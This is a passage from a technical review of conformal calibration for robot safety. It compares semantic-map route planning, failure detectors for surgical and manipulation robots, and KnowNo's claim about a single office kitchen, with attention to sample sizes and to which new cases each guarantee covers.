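The semantic-map study by Sundarsingh and colleagues comes closest to treating each home as one calibration example. Its robot drives through an unknown outdoor area and builds a map divided into cells. For each cell, the map gives the probabilities that it contains a person, a car, a truck, a tree and nothing. The robot must stay at least 4 metres from people, 2 metres from trucks, 1 metre from cars and half a metre from trees.

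Calibrating on single cells would not protect a whole mission. If every cell had an independent 10% chance of a missing label, a route past 100 cells would almost certainly include an error. Sundarsingh and colleagues instead give each environment one score, its worst error anywhere:

s = max over all paths, times and observed cells of (1 − probability of the true label).

The protection of the whole mission then follows in three steps:

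1. By the rank argument, the new environment's score is at most T with probability at least 1 − α.
2. When it is, every observed cell gives its true label a probability of at least 1 − T, at every moment and on every path. The robot lists all labels that reach this probability, so the true one is always on the list.
3. The robot keeps the largest distance that any label on the list requires. If a cell may hold a tree or a person, it stays 4 metres away. It therefore keeps a safe distance from whatever is there.

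Here α corresponds to δ in the most-homes guarantee, and the permitted miss rate within an environment is zero. A stricter threshold sends the robot along a different path, but the score already covers that path because it is the maximum over all paths.

Nobody can check infinitely many paths, so Sundarsingh and colleagues used ten random ones per environment, which makes their guarantee across all paths only approximate. They also assume that the robot can see in all directions, although their camera covered 90 degrees. Finally, they assume that exploring always narrows the lists enough for the robot to find a route.

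The design needs a lot of data. Fifty environments, with ten paths through each and a true label for every cell, yield only 50 scores. The design also makes the robot cautious, as a comparison in the same 61 new environments shows.

| Planner | Every true label on the lists | Missions completed safely | Average path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the most likely label | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Uses the map's own probabilities, 90% target | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
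| Calibrated, 90% target | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |

The calibrated robot's path was 47% longer than the path of the planner that trusted the most likely label. In many of the uncalibrated planners' failures, the map had labelled a person partly hidden by trees as a tree. The mission success rate exceeded the 90% target because a wrong label does not always bring the robot too close to something.

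A maximum also becomes stricter as missions get longer. Suppose a manufacturer wanted a household robot to have a 90% chance of catching all of a home's first 40 harmful actions. If misses were independent, the miss rate per action could be at most 0.26%.

One computer program generated all the calibration environments by placing a car, a truck and a person at random among nine trees in fixed positions. When Sundarsingh and colleagues varied the number and position of the trees and changed the light to dawn or dusk, the lists contained every true label in only 80.3% of environments, and the trees had a larger effect than the light.

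### Failure detectors calibrated on successful runs

Other researchers use conformal calibration to detect when a robot's behaviour looks wrong. Failures are rare and varied, so these detectors usually learn from successful runs.

Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, built a failure detector for a surgical robot. Their model learns how the camera image normally changes after each command, and the score measures how unusual the actual change is. They keep only the highest score from each run because the moments within a run overlap, so each run counts as one calibration example. They calibrated the detector separately for each of four tasks on 19 successful runs, the minimum for α = 0.05, so each task's threshold was the highest score among its 19 runs.

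With only 19 independent calibration runs, the true false-alarm rate has a 38% chance of exceeding 5% and a 14% chance of exceeding 10%. The detector with a camera at the instrument's wrist raised false alarms in two of 20 successful runs of one task, placing a ring over a post, and in none of the 60 runs of the other three tasks. Two false alarms in 20 runs are unsurprising with such a small calibration set.

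Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, had even fewer examples for a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. They set the threshold on seven successful runs, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 15%, and tested it on the other seven successful runs and nine failures. They repeated this for 32 random splits of the 14 successful runs. The detector accepted 87.9% of successful runs on average, but the standard deviation across splits was 17 percentage points. The conformal proof does not cover the average of the 32 thresholds, because that average has no known rank among the scores.

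Ward and colleagues warn that successive moments in a run are correlated, so they are not exchangeable. Using one score per run avoids this problem if the runs are exchangeable. They add that worn hardware, drifting sensors, or changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour can invalidate the guarantee, so a robot in long-term use may need recalibration.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) describes a detector called Sentinel, first published in 2024. Part of it measures how much the robot's successive plans contradict one another and adds this up into one score for the run. Agia set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from successful runs, using 50 runs for each simulated task and ten for a real robot that pushed a chair. Ten runs are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 5%, because even setting the threshold at the highest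 of ten scores only limits the rate to 1/11, or 9.1%.

In one of Agia's comparisons, a detector that looked for unfamiliar camera images raised false alarms in 2% of successful runs with familiar boxes and in all successful runs with boxes of new sizes. The rate for the detector based on contradictory plans rose only from 6% to 7%. Both detectors' thresholds came from the same 50 runs, so the difference came from the choice of score.

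In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) try to prepare for new conditions by creating some in advance. They add distracting objects to the scene or reword the instruction, run the robot again, and include the new runs in both training and calibration. With these runs included, a measure of how well the detector separates success from failure on a real robot arm rose from 0.26 to 0.38 with one control model and from 0.55 to 0.67 with another. The test runs included new objects, tasks and lighting.

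These figures combine results for permitted false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%, so they do not show whether the detector stayed within any particular limit. Rajaprakash and colleagues say their method does not restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary changes. The method may still fail when a change is unlike the ones they created.

### False alarms and missed failures

A detector calibrated on successful runs has a bound on false alarms and none on missed failures. A detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the bound perfectly. Huang and colleagues ran the same method at the same α with a camera at the wrist and with a fixed camera:

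| Camera | False alarms in 80 successful runs | Missed failures in 320 failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| At the wrist | 2.5% | 4.4% |
| Fixed | 0% | 53.8% |

With the fixed camera, the detector had fewer false alarms than the bound allowed, yet it missed more than half of the failures.

The household robot's bound instead limits misses but not needless stops. A failure detector could also have a bound on misses. With 19 failed runs, the developer could set the threshold at the lowest of the runs' peak scores and raise an alarm at or above it, which would limit missed failures to 5%. Agia likewise notes that guaranteeing failure detection would require failed runs as well as successful ones.

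The difficulty is finding failed runs that resemble future failures. In the surgical tests, Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of the 320 failures by making the robot drop things, pushing tissue aside or blurring the picture with simulated blood. The wrist-camera detector missed 1.3% of these but 12.2% of the 90 failures that the robot produced by itself. If all future failures were like those 90, the miss rate could be well above a limit calibrated on this mixture.

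### Which new cases each guarantee covers

The measured rates in these studies are mostly close to their targets, but they come from different kinds of new cases.

| Study | One example | Calibration examples | Target | Measured | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues, office kitchen | One scenario | 400 | At least 85% correct plans | 87% | Scenarios |
| Ren and colleagues, food sorting | One sequence of steps | 400 | At least 75% correct plans | 76% | Sequences |
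| Zhao and colleagues, reaching for objects | One joystick input | The user's own inputs so far | 90% coverage in the long run | 90.2% to 91.9% for two users played by a researcher, less for three novices | Movements, and for the novices the users |
| Sundarsingh and colleagues | One environment | 50 | At least 90% of environments without a missing label | 90.2% | Environments from the same program |
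| Huang and colleagues, wrist camera | One successful run | 19 per task | At most 5% false alarms | 2.5% | Runs of the same tasks |
| Ward and colleagues | One successful run | 7 | At most 15% false alarms | 12.1% | Runs from the same dataset |
| Agia, chair | One successful run | 10 | At most 5% false alarms | 1 in 10 | Runs of the same task |

Combining a run's moments into one score removes the dependence between those moments, but runs can also depend on one another. One person supplied all the surgical demonstrations, using synthetic tissue, and Huang and colleagues call for more operators and more varied tissue. Nineteen runs on one piece of synthetic tissue could support a bound for the next run on it, but a surgeon wants a bound for the next patient. Similarly, 19 runs in one home provide little information about other homes.

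A manufacturer that treats each home as one calibration example can still choose what to measure within it, such as the miss rate over all harmful actions or the single worst error. Using the worst error gives the stricter threshold.

### KnowNo's claim with the kitchen as the unit

KnowNo claims that, with 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, the office-kitchen robot's options include an acceptable one in at least 85% of new scenarios. The scenarios differ in their objects and instructions, but they all take place at a counter beside waste bins in an office kitchen. For a guarantee about a different kitchen, the 400 calibration scenarios therefore count as one example.

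With calibration data from only one kitchen, HCP puts half the total weight at infinity. The threshold is therefore infinite for any permitted miss rate below 50%, and the robot would present all five options every time. With a finite threshold, the strongest claim would be that, in a new kitchen, the robot's options include an acceptable one with probability at least 50%. If the correlation ρ between misses in the same kitchen were 0.2, the manufacturer would learn as much about kitchens in general from the 400 scenarios as from five independent ones.

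Six kitchens would be enough for an 85% guarantee that averages over calibration sets. To keep the 99% confidence as well, the manufacturer would need 29 kitchens and would have to set T at the highest score from any of them, because 0.85^29 is just under 1%. The 400 scenarios would come to about 14 per kitchen. Labelling them would take no longer than before, but someone would have to visit each kitchen.

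This calculation may understate how well KnowNo would perform. Its language model receives a list of objects rather than a view of the room, so the layout of a new kitchen might hardly matter. In that case ρ would be small and the original threshold might work nearly as well elsewhere. But households can also differ in what they mean by an instruction. For example, one family may always use the blue bowl in the microwave, while another may keep it for the dog. Scenarios from a single kitchen cannot show how large such differences are, so the manufacturer would have to collect scenarios from several households and record which household each one came from.
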